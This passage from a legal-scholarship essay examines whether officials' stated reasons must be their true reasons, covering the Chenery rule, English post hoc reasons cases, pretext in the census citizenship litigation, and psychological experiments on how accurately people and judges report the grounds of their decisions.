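The first purpose fits the facts well. Duke's memo presented the end of DACA as something the law required, while Nielsen's presented it partly as a choice. The public can credit or blame a government for a choice only if the government makes it openly. The second purpose is only partly met. Nielsen wrote after three courts had found fault with Duke's explanation, which is a good reason to distrust what she added but does not show that Duke's reason was the actual one. In June 2017 the same department had ended a related programme for parents, partly because of the new administration's enforcement priorities. Similar priorities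 may have influenced the decision on DACA three months later, though Duke's memo did not mention them. If they did, the Court excluded some of the actual reasons because they were given late.

### True reasons that come too late

English courts have faced this problem more directly, because officials have told them that the stated reason was not the real one. Andrei Ermakov moved from Greece and asked Westminster City Council in London for housing. In January 1994 the council refused because it found that he had made himself homeless intentionally. It wrote that he had accommodation in Greece and that it was not satisfied that his family had suffered harassment there. By June the council had admitted that its stated reason was inaccurate. Its principal homelessness officer swore a statement giving fundamentally different reasons.

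In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to rely on a new statement of the reasons for a decision and quashed the decision. Lord Justice Hutchison said officials may sometimes use late evidence to correct a slip or clarify a phrase. As quoted in a digest of the case, he said the function of such evidence should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not ...". He thought a public body would rarely save a decision by producing "true reasons significantly different from the stated reasons".

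So an English court may refuse to consider a reason even if it assumes the reason was the actual ground for the decision. This makes sense because if councils could replace a bad letter with a sworn statement months later, they would have less incentive to write an accurate letter, and applicants would sue without knowing what they had to rebut. But it also means a court can decide a case without finding out why the official acted.

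The same thing happened to a planning committee in Cornwall, whose case the UK Human Rights Blog describes in *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013). A local policy allowed no more than about 12 houses, and the committee approved 25. Its formal reasons misstated the policy. The council produced evidence that all the members had understood the policy and known that the proposal exceeded its limit. The trial judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal would not let the evidence contradict the official record.

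In England, officials can also repair a decision more quickly, by sending a later letter that gives the missing reasons. The Upper Tribunal's *R (on the application of Ellis) v Secretary of State* (2020) concerned Michael Ellis, a Jamaican man who had completed six years of temporary permission to stay. Under the government's policy, people in his position would normally get permanent permission. In March 2019 an official gave him three more years instead, without explaining the departure from the policy. He sued in June. In November, after the tribunal had allowed his case to proceed, the same official sent another letter, which gave Ellis's criminal convictions as the reason.

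Mr Justice Chamberlain said a public body may rely on such a letter in four situations: to clarify its earlier reasons, to make a fresh decision, to deal with new material, or to admit that the earlier decision was flawed and replace it with another to the same effect. The November letter could not clarify reasons that the official had never given, so the March decision was unlawful. But Chamberlain treated the letter as a valid fresh decision. A statute requires judges to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error, unless there is an exceptional public interest. Since the same official had now reached the same outcome with adequate reasons, Chamberlain dismissed the claim.

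Ellis was in a weaker position than the people who sued over DACA, though officials in both cases had written that they were adding to an earlier decision. The American justices accepted Nielsen's description of what she was doing, while Chamberlain treated the official's letter as more than the official said it was. His confidence about the outcome also rests on thin evidence, because an official whose department is already defending a refusal in court has an obvious motive to reach the same answer again. The convictions may well have been the actual ground, since the March letter cited them in refusing permanent permission under a different set of rules. But Chamberlain himself found it unclear whether the official had considered the length of stay at all in March, and if not, there was no earlier ground to discover.

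### After the announcement, or only after the outcome is settled

A reason can be "post hoc" in two senses. An official may write it after announcing the decision, as the officers did in *Ermakov* and *Ellis*, or may settle the outcome privately, then compose a reason and announce the two together.

Suppose an agency head decides to cancel a research programme because a political ally dislikes it. Staff then spend three weeks looking for a lawful justification and find that the programme's financial reports were late. The agency publishes the cancellation with ten pages on financial reporting. Under *Chenery*, a court will judge the cancellation by those pages, because they are the grounds the agency gave when it acted. If the agency had published a one-line cancellation and produced the same ten pages after a lawsuit, the court would have refused to consider them, even though the pages are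 equally inaccurate about the actual reason in both cases.

Judges apply the *Chenery* rule by comparing dates on documents, so they can easily see that a memo was written nine months after the decision was announced. They usually don't know when the official actually made up their mind. They can sometimes set aside a decision because its stated reason was a pretext, as the Supreme Court did with the census citizenship question in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), but they need evidence of what happened inside the agency. Reasons drafted by an AI model would not break the rule if they were ready when the decision was announced.

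Honest officials also write their reasons after deciding. A visa officer who refuses an applicant because she finds his savings too low may type that reason five minutes later, and the explanation is still faithful because it records the thinking that led to the refusal. Readers cannot tell from the date on a text whether the official worked out the reason before or after settling the outcome.

A remand can make an after-the-fact rationale harder to detect. In 1943 the court would not consider the experience argument because it came after the SEC's order. When the SEC issued the order again, it included the argument, and the court accepted it. The rule would have worked the same way whether the commissioners had reconsidered the matter with open minds or settled on the old result before they began drafting.

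### The constitutional defence

Stack argues that the rule rests on the US Constitution as well as on distrust of government lawyers. The Constitution limits how far Congress can delegate its powers to agencies, and courts today usually ask only whether the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Stack defends a second, neglected condition, that a grant of power is valid only if the agency must state its grounds for using it. He argues that *Chenery* enforces this condition. The rule ensures that officials who answer to the public have adopted the grounds, and it encourages them to decide rationally. His argument also suggests that the President should have to state grounds when using powers granted by statute.

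This theory explains the contrast with legislation well, because Congress uses its own power when it passes a statute, whereas an agency uses power delegated to it on conditions. The theory's implications for *Regents* are less clear. Nielsen ran the department and had personally adopted the reasons in her memo, so a concern with accountable officials seems to favour Kavanaugh. The majority's position is easier to defend if stating the grounds is a condition of using the power at all, because an official can't meet that condition nine months after using the power. But an official can meet it with any adequate statement, including one that staff wrote after the outcome was settled. Stack's defence is therefore a good argument for making officials take public responsibility for a reason, but a much weaker argument that the reason was the actual ground for the decision.

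### The case for a flexible rule

Richard Murphy, who wrote the 2018 article on evading the rule, had earlier criticized the rule itself in *Chenery Unmasked* (2012). He argues that it is too categorical because relying on a late reason is sometimes sensible. In his view, judges made the rule to encourage responsible agencies and efficient courts, and the Constitution does not require it, so judges can replace it with a test of what is reasonable in each case. Murphy quotes Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge, who would have relaxed the ban where a lawyer's explanation "may be a winner" and everyone knows that the agency would gladly accept it.

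The *Chenery* litigation supports him on efficiency. The SEC took two years to reissue its order without hearing any new evidence, and the managers spent another two in court before they lost. Wald's test is less persuasive. An agency being sued would accept almost any explanation that could win the case, so its willingness is no evidence of why it acted. Agencies would also have less reason to work out their grounds before deciding if they knew that courts would consider after-the-fact explanations.

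Murphy's most serious charge is that courts already evade the rule, sometimes without admitting it. He calls this "cheating on Chenery". The cases show how easily a judge who wants to uphold a decision could do this, by reading the original reasons generously without acknowledging a new one. The SEC's 1941 order found that the managers' shares made the plan "detrimental to the interests of investors". Black read this as the agency's own expert judgment and would have upheld the order, while Frankfurter read it as a conclusion drawn from case law. Nielsen's point about legally doubtful policies could similarly pass for an elaboration of Duke's claim that DACA was unlawful, though Roberts thought the two reasons clearly different.

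Murphy infers that courts should weigh late reasons openly instead of pretending not to. That would be an improvement, but *Ellis* suggests a possible drawback. In that case the law did require the judge to ask whether the result would have been the same, and a letter written during the lawsuit was enough to answer the question.

### Outcomes after a remand

Remands look like a waste of time if agencies nearly always reach the same result again. The SEC reached the same result in *Chenery*, and the Home Office, the British interior ministry, did so in *Ellis* before the judge had ruled. Nielsen also kept the original result when a trial court invited her to explain the end of DACA again. But three prominent cases cannot establish how common this is, and even a reliable rate would be hard to interpret.

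Suppose courts send 200 decisions back to agencies. In 100 of them the agency had a sound ground but stated it badly, and in the other 100 it had no sound ground. Suppose also that agencies repeat 95 of the sound decisions and, because they dislike backing down, 80 of the unsound ones. Agencies then repeat 175 of the 200 decisions, or 87.5%. A repeated result is only weak evidence that the original decision was sound, because it raises the probability from 50% to 54% (95 out of 175). A changed result is more informative, because 20 of the 25 changed decisions were unsound.

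With these invented numbers, a judge who refused every remand because the agency would probably make the same decision again would be right in seven cases out of eight. Most of the judge's mistakes would harm people whose cases the agency had decided without sound grounds.

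## Pretexts and how far courts look behind stated reasons

An agency head who cancels a research programme to please a political ally, but blames late financial reports, is using a pretext. Boilerplate is often true but uninformative. A post hoc rationale comes too late, but it may be accurate, as the council's second set of reasons in *Ermakov* may have been. A pretext can be detailed, given when the decision is announced and supported by evidence, since the programme's reports may really have been late.

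This is a pretext because the agency head knows that the late reports did not decide the matter. If the agency head had come to believe that they did, the explanation would be just as inaccurate, but it would be honest self-deception. Questioning under oath might expose a pretext, but a self-deceived agency head would sincerely repeat the same account.

### Why judges seldom question officials

American courts rarely let litigants question officials about how they reached a decision. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the last of four rulings in a dispute about the fees that livestock agents charged at the Kansas City stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture lowered the fees in 1933, and the agents sued. The Court struck down the order because of procedural defects, and in 1939 the Secretary set the same fees again for the same period. A trial court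 let the agents question him at length about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. They emphasised a memorandum in their favour that he had disregarded.

Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may question a judge this way about a judgment, and Frankfurter thought administrators deserved the same respect, assuming both were "men of conscience and intellectual discipline". Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that the new order kept nearly every cost finding from 1933, "even to the fourth decimal place", although business conditions had changed. The repeated findings are some evidence that the Secretary had settled on the old result, but the majority was satisfied that he had weighed the changes.

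The comparison with judges suited this case because the Secretary had held a hearing and ruled on evidence much as a judge would. It is weaker for a minister who chooses a policy after private meetings with staff and lobbyists. Other arguments for restraint apply to both kinds of decision. Questioning officials takes their time, may discourage frank advice, and makes one branch of government interrogate another.

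Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials have done their duty properly unless there is evidence otherwise. In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Justice Thurgood Marshall limited both this presumption and the *Morgan* rule. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis. Federal law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and he had not explained why he thought there was none. The government defended his decision with sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit.

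Marshall rejected those statements as post hoc rationalisations and sent the case back to the trial court to review the decision on the full administrative record (the materials the agency had considered). If the record did not explain the decision, the court could require the officials to testify. But where officials had made findings at the time of the decision, a challenger would need to make "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before the court could require their testimony.

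The rule gives officials a good motive to write reasons promptly, since those who write nothing may have to testify. They have less motive to write true reasons, because a prompt false one normally protects them from questioning just as well. Questioning might reveal bad faith, but a challenger needs evidence of bad faith before being allowed to question officials, and must look for that evidence in a record the agency compiles.

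### The census citizenship question

The fullest test of these rules is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The American census determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives and how much federal money it receives. In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, which no census had done since 1950. Eighteen states, several cities and immigrant groups sued because they expected households with noncitizens not to respond. Some states would lose federal funds if the census missed as few as 2% of these households.

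Ross's only stated reason was that the Department of Justice had asked for citizenship data for each census block to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Act forbids drawing electoral districts in ways that dilute minority votes. The Census Bureau had advised Ross to supply the data from existing government records instead of a new question, but he decided to use both.

Chief Justice John Roberts and four other justices found that choice reasonable. Using records alone, the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, and adding the question would have reduced that number to 13.8 million. The Bureau predicted that the question would lower the response rate of noncitizen households by 5.1%, but it based that figure on differences for which it could not rule out other causes. The justices concluded that Ross had weighed the evidence and explained his decision,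 and that judges could not substitute their own preference for his.

If the courts had seen only his memo and the Bureau's analyses, the case would probably have ended there. But in June 2018, soon after filing the administrative record, the government, at the Justice Department's urging, added a second memo from Ross. In it, he disclosed that he had been considering a citizenship question since early 2017 and had asked the Justice Department whether it would request one. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete. The trial court agreed, and the government accepted that more than 12,000 more pages belonged in it. The court also ordered officials to testify, though the Supreme Court blocked the questioning of Ross.

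The documents and testimony showed that Ross began working towards a citizenship question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director did not know why he wanted it, but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When those attempts failed, he asked staff whether Ross could act without a request. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General. Their letter drew heavily on material from Ross's own department. The lawyers then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

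Roberts did not object to any of these steps individually. A new department head may arrive with a policy in mind, seek allies and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for it. A court also may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency had unstated ones. But here the only stated reason "seems to have been contrived". Roberts wrote that the law requires genuine justifications, which courts and the public can examine. He sent the decision back to the department but said the Court was not holding the decision itself invalid.

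Roberts was the only justice who found the choice reasonable but voted to send it back. The four who joined him on pretext thought the choice was unreasonable, but Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for them, agreed that the pretext alone was enough to justify sending it back. Breyer noted that the official who wrote the Justice Department's letter had conceded that the question was "not necessary" for enforcing the Act.

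The policy director's search is the most telling evidence. If Homeland Security had agreed to help, Ross would presumably have announced the same question with a reason about immigration or security. When officials would attach any reason they can obtain to a decision they have already made, that reason did not produce the decision. The search does not show what did, and the litigation never established it either. After a trial and 12,000 pages of material, the trial judge concluded that Ross had acted for unknown reasons unrelated to voting rights, and that the challengers had not proved a discriminatory motive.

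### The dissents

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He thought pretext could matter, if at all, only where the stated reason "did not factor at all" in the decision, and that the evidence did not show this. Ross's staff had approached Homeland Security, but he thought this might only mean that they saw several uses for citizenship data. Five other Justice Department lawyers had reviewed the letter requesting the citizenship question, and Ross had adjusted his plan after hearing from the Bureau. Thomas argued that the presumption of regularity requires judges to accept an innocent reading when it is equally plausible.

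These points show that Ross may have had respectable reasons, but they do little to show that the reason in his memo was one of them. He had been pursuing the question for months before anyone suggested voting rights. He might have given up without a request from another department, but that would only make the request a condition for going ahead and would not explain why he wanted the question.

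Thomas's warning about the consequences is harder to answer. He thought opponents of any major policy could now put together a similar story of pretext, and gave the example of a 2015 order on internet regulation that critics attributed to pressure from President Obama. Justice Samuel Alito, who thought courts should not have reviewed the citizenship question at all, added that any of about 1,000 trial judges might now order Cabinet officers to be questioned.

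Some invented numbers illustrate this concern. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 challenged decisions rest on pretexts, and that judges allow officials to be questioned whenever they see warning signs like those the trial judge first relied on, such as a minister who arrived with a fixed preference and overruled career staff. If such signs appear in 80% of the pretextual decisions and 20% of the honest ones, judges would allow questioning in 40 pretextual cases and 190 honest ones. Only about one in six cases with questioning would involve a pretext.

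The Court treated internal documents as the first step. It agreed that the trial judge had ordered testimony too early, but held that the 12,000 pages later justified most of it. This approach protects honest officials fairly well, but it makes a challenger's success depend on what officials wrote down and kept. Ross's staff left many emails, and his second memo prompted the search for them. A minister who gives instructions by telephone leaves much less to find, and a refused visa applicant will rarely have the means to look. Courts therefore find few pretexts, which is not good evidence that pretexts are rare.

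### After the ruling

In principle, Ross could have decided again and given his real reasons. But the government had told the justices that it had to finalise the questionnaire by the end of June, and they ruled on 27 June. SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, reported that day that the administration could still try again but was running out of time. The government gave up on adding the question in July, and the Congressional Research Service (2019), Congress's research staff, thought this would probably end the remaining lawsuits.

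Congress had also been trying to learn the actual reason for the citizenship question. According to NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*, a House committee voted on 12 June to hold Ross and the Attorney General in contempt for withholding documents about it. A committee can ask for the reason without first showing bad faith, but it may still struggle to get an answer.

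Thomas hoped the census ruling would be "a ticket good for this day and this train only", and the Supreme Court has since read it narrowly. A year later, in *Regents*, Roberts reviewed the government's stated reason for ending DACA, that the programme was unlawful, without asking whether it was the real reason. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), a lower court had faulted the government for defending its decision to end a policy of returning asylum seekers to Mexico while it wrote a new explanation. Roberts held that courts should not hold an administration's existing policy preference against its later explanation. Lower courts can still use the census ruling where the evidence of pretext is strong, and one relied on it in a case about cancelled humanities grants.

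Together, these decisions let officials choose a policy for political reasons and then ask lawyers how to carry it out legally. The census ruling applies when the stated policy reason is invented. But its emphasis on a "sole stated reason" suggests that officials could easily guard against it by listing several reasons and making sure at least one played some part in the decision.

### Must the stated reason be the true one?

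Roberts wrote that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The duty to give reasons exists so that people can contest decisions, courts can review them, and the public can hold officials to account.
2. These purposes require the actual ground of the decision.
3. A stated reason can be adequate, meaning lawful and supported by the evidence, without being the actual ground.
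4. So an adequate reason is not enough.

The census case establishes the third premise, and few people would deny the first. The second is open to dispute, because a judge can check whether a reason is lawful and fits the evidence without knowing whether anyone acted on it. This is roughly how Thomas understood the judge's task.

But some decisions require an official to weigh a benefit against a cost. Ross's memo said the need for citizenship data outweighed the risk of a less accurate count. The judges who upheld that judgment deferred to it because Congress had left the weighing to him. If he wanted the citizenship question for some other purpose, he may never have asked whether better voting-rights data was worth the risk, in which case the judges were deferring to a judgment nobody had made. For decisions of this kind, even a reviewing court needs to know the actual ground. The second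 premise is less secure where the law leaves no choice, since an applicant who is plainly ineligible for a benefit must be refused it whatever the official thought of her.

Legal scholars have discussed sincerity mostly in relation to judges. In *Judicial Sincerity*, the law professor Micah Schwartzman (2008) argues that judges should not make statements they think "false or seriously misleading", because deception is ordinarily wrong. He distinguishes sincerity from the more demanding standard of candour. Roughly, a sincere judge believes the justification in the opinion, while a fully candid one also discloses whatever else influenced the decision. Schwartzman thinks candour may be desirable but sincerity is enough for a legitimate judgment. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, finds that almost nobody argues against candour and that defining it is the harder problem.

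The definition of pretext matters in the census case. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of a companion case about questioning officials, the government wanted judges to look beyond the record only with evidence that the official disbelieved the stated reasons, had irreversibly prejudged the issue, or had acted on a forbidden ground. Ross might pass the first of these tests, because he may well have believed that the data would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, even if he did not act on that belief. But his memo presented the decision as a response to another department's request without mentioning that he had sought the request himself. This was seriously misleading whatever he believed about the data, so the memo fails even the weaker standard of sincerity.

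Whether the arguments about judges extend to administrators depends partly on how accountable administrators are to voters. Krotoszynski (2022) contrasts politicians, whom voters can remove, with federal judges, who serve for life and whose legitimacy therefore depends more on giving sincere reasons. A Cabinet secretary falls between the two because he answers to an elected President. But elections are a poor substitute for true reasons, since voters cannot punish a President for a motive they do not know about.

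### When officials might conceal their reasons

Mathilde Cohen's *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010) asks when legal decision-makers may lie. *Insincere Rules* mentions that some scholars think less than full disclosure helps judges on the same court get along. The essay itself argues that judges have an incentive to announce rules they do not fully mean because they cannot check everyone who applies their precedents. An immigration department might similarly publish a threshold of 5,000 euros while intending to accept 4,000, because it expects some officers to be lax.

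Most good reasons for concealment justify silence but not a false statement. Suppose a visa officer refuses an applicant because of a tip from an informant. A letter citing "security grounds that we cannot disclose" protects the informant and lets the applicant know that something has been withheld. Citing "insufficient assets" would also protect the informant, but it would lead her to save money that will not help. The case for lying is stronger when silence would give the secret away. If only people under surveillance receive the letter about security, receiving it reveals that they are being watched. Even then, the department could send a vaguer letter to many applicants, though some of them would lose a useful explanation.

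### Many minds, mixed motives and good decisions

A common objection to requiring true reasons is that the people in an agency can have different motives. Dozens of people worked on the citizenship question, and some of the Justice Department's lawyers may have sincerely wanted the data. But Congress had given the decision to the Secretary, so the relevant motives were his. The objection is stronger for a commission. Suppose five members vote three to two to close a factory, and one member of the majority acts on safety, another on cost, and the third on party loyalty. The published order cites only safety. That reason did affect the result, because the vote would have gone the other way without it, but the same is true of each reason the order omits. The commission could still give a sincere explanation if all three accepted the safety argument as sufficient, or if each published their own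 reason.

Individual officials also have mixed motives. When they do, it is fairer to ask whether the stated reason would have been enough by itself than whether the official would have decided differently without it. Suppose a minister cancels a contract because the supplier is failing and also because she dislikes its owner, and either reason would have been enough. She would have cancelled it even if the supplier had performed well, yet its failure was one of her actual reasons. If she cites only the failure, she passes the first test, although her explanation is incomplete. Ross probably fails it, since nothing suggests that a concern for voting-rights data would have led him to propose the question. Courts have good cause to tolerate incomplete reasons, because almost any important decision has a political side. But this tolerance also lets a minister who acts mostly from dislike safely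 cite a minor failing in the supplier's work, provided that it played some part in her decision.

The last objection is that a good decision should stand whatever motivated it. Alito thought it obvious that a government may ask how many of its residents are citizens, and if the question was worth asking, Ross's motives did not change that. A remand partly answers this objection, because it lets the agency keep the decision if it can defend it honestly. A remand usually causes some delay. In the census case, the printing deadline was three days away, so the delay was enough to keep the question off the form.

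## How well people report the grounds of their own decisions

Wilbur Ross knew that he had asked for the request he cited. But officials can also misreport the grounds of their decisions in good faith, because they don't know what those grounds were. This is hard for a court to detect when it has only one decision and one explanation. Experimenters, however, can randomly vary one fact, see whether people decide differently, and check whether anyone mentions that fact when giving reasons.

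### Explanations of everyday choices

The best-known studies are by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

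In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. For example, learning "ocean-moon" might make a student more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never cited one as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

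Some of those explanations were probably correct. If 10 students in 100 would have said "Tide" anyway and the word pair raised the number to 20, half of those 20 would have said it without the prompt. The experiment shows that the students as a group left out a cause, but it doesn't show which of them the word pair influenced. The same limit applies to the experiments on judges below.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by looking for something that would plausibly cause such a choice, not by remembering how they made it, and that this search feels like introspection. One experiment tested the idea with a job application for a counselling post. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said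 how much each fact had affected each rating.

Participants' reports of what influenced their rating of the applicant's intelligence were very accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 between the reported and actual effects (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments of an applicant. Their guesses closely matched the participants' reports on all four qualities, including the three on which the reports were wrong. The participants apparently knew no more about their own judgments than strangers did. However, each correlation covers only five facts, so the exact figures mean little.

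Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were also poor. They also accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection are wrong about what introspection could be expected to reveal.

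A later experiment makes embarrassment a less likely explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of 354 such rounds. They detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even including those they reported only afterwards.

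In the other rounds, people explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations were which rated these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real choices. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of the two sets and found very few differences. Some explanations could not have been true, because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had. Others accurately described the face the person had originally chosen, as when someone praised a smile while holding the picture of a solemn woman.

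The experiment suggests that readers can't judge an explanation's accuracy by its detail or confidence, which are the qualities a court looks for in a refusal letter. It doesn't show how often official reasons are wrong, because choosing between faces is a trivial task and officials are not usually tricked about what they decided.

### When people do know

The most substantial recent evidence that people can report the grounds of their decisions fairly accurately comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine respects, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. The researchers used statistical models to estimate from these choices how much weight each person gave to each feature, then compared the estimates with the weights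 people said they had used. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers judged the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices, so those people were not just repeating common beliefs about what matters in a home. The results surprised 147 decision scientists, who had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

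Part of the conflict with the older research is about method. Morris and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the features, when many people take shortcuts such as looking only at the most important one. But the studies also tested different things. The features of the homes were in plain view and were all respectable reasons for choosing a home, and participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose. This is a good test of whether people know how they weigh relevant facts, but it doesn't test whether they notice an irrelevant one.

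Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the grounds of their decisions accurately when their profession teaches them what should count, and gave university admissions officials as an example. They expected people to be especially unaware of how they are influenced by the order in which they see things and by contrast with the previous item. They also thought explanations would become more stereotyped over time.

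A visa officer can therefore probably report fairly accurately how much weight she gives savings and travel history, but she is poor at telling whether she was stricter with an applicant because the previous file was excellent or because of the applicant's nationality. In a refusal letter, she has to explain only how she weighed factors like savings and travel history.

### What moved the federal judges

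In an experiment closer to official decisions, Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes with a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. In the case materials, reproduced in the *Online Appendix* (2026), a trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes committed in Bosnia by an allied army he had supplied. The only legal question was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and the prosecution conceded that he must go free if it did.

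The researchers gave some judges a precedent that rejected the requirement of specific direction and gave others one that supported it. They also varied details about the general that had no bearing on his guilt. He was either Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired the United Serbia Party, or Ante Horvat, a Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission and whose brief expressed deep regret for the bloodshed.

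Spamann and Klöhn detected no effect of the precedent, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other points of law and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

With so few judges, the researchers could have missed a modest effect of the precedent. The two men also differed in several ways, so the results don't show whether nationality, later career or remorse made the difference. And if the change of defendant swayed judges in only one direction, 55% of them would have decided the same way for either man, and the legal reasons those judges gave may have been accurate.

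The experiment also cannot show that the judges were unaware of what influenced them. A judge who felt sorry for Horvat would have known that sympathy is not a legal ground for acquittal, so might have left it out. Of these studies, the photograph study gives the best evidence that people can be honestly mistaken about their reasons, and the study of judges the best evidence that the reasons professionals give can omit what decided a case.

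A judge's written reasons can still be good evidence of how she understood the law, even when they are poor evidence of why she ruled as she did. The prosecution's brief contained a misprint, which said that a precedent had "required" an element it had rejected. The *Online Appendix* reports that, judging by their reasons, none of the judges were misled.

Unlike the American judges, who discussed a precedent that had no detectable effect on them, Chinese judges rarely mentioned a precedent that did influence them, according to Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*. Judges in China may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. In both countries, the reasons followed the local rules about what a judgment may contain. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, also found that legally irrelevant facts swayed Chinese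 judges, who could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result.

In a later, preregistered experiment, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 American federal judges a car accident case and found no sign that sympathy mattered. The earlier 45-point gap is therefore not a general measure of bias among federal judges. The results may differ because a war crimes trial arouses stronger feelings than a car accident. But the later experiment also found at best weak evidence that the law mattered, so it gives little support to the view that legal reasons explain outcomes.

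Researchers have also given the war crimes case to law students and an AI model. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report that 91 students at elite American law schools followed the law rather than their sympathies, the reverse of what the judges did. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, also followed precedent rather than sympathy. This makes its decisions look more lawyerly than the judges', but it doesn't show whether an AI model's written reasons match what drove its output.

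### Whether writing reasons changes the decision

Writing reasons may improve a decision even if those reasons misreport why it was made. Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that lawyers generally expect writing reasons, and knowing that others will read them, to make judges think harder and keep closer to the law. The Supreme Court of Canada made a similar claim about officials.

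In the most direct test, Liu (2018, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*) gave serving Chinese judges material designed to make them dislike a defendant. The material affected judges significantly less if they had to write down their reasons before deciding. In a second study, making judges deliberate for a set period worked about as well, so the benefit may come from having to stop and think rather than from writing.

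In a third study, Liu looked at what happens when judges delegate the writing, as many do to their clerks. Delegation reinforced the bias, perhaps because judges examine a conclusion less carefully when someone else has to find the arguments for it. If the same is true of government, a minister who leaves the reasons to staff loses the benefit of writing them and may decide worse than one who gives no reasons.

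In the first study, the judges who did better wrote before they decided. An official who settles on a refusal and then picks a paragraph to support it is writing afterwards, and the experiment offers no evidence that this improves anything.

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the evidence on when it reduces people's biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves, and when they do not know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. People who know the audience's views tend to move towards them, and people who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments to defend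 it.

In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

A duty to give reasons meets some of these conditions better than others. Officials know about it in advance, and a court may well care how they decided. But an officer who handles similar files every day learns which wording courts accept, and she may put her effort into that wording instead of into the applicant's evidence. An officer defending an old refusal in a lawsuit is in the worst position, since she has committed herself publicly and knows what her department wants her to say.

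A duty to give reasons can improve decisions without making the reasons faithful. Suppose that dislike of the defendant would lead 30 judges in 100 to convict when they would otherwise acquit, and that writing reasons first reduces this to 10. Twenty defendants are better off, but none of the 100 judgments mentions dislike, and nobody can tell from the text which 10 convictions still depend on it.

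### The purposes that survive

If officials often cannot report what moved them, the duty to give reasons can still be defended as an aid to careful thought, provided that the person who decides also works out the reasons before the outcome is settled. Schauer's argument about commitment is almost unaffected, because it does not depend on the officer being right about why she refused.

Judges can also still check whether a stated reason is lawful and fits the evidence. Deferring to an official's weighing of costs and benefits is as risky when she is honestly wrong about her own motives as it was in the census case. The government's documents revealed the problem in that case, but an honest official who is mistaken about her motives leaves no such documents.

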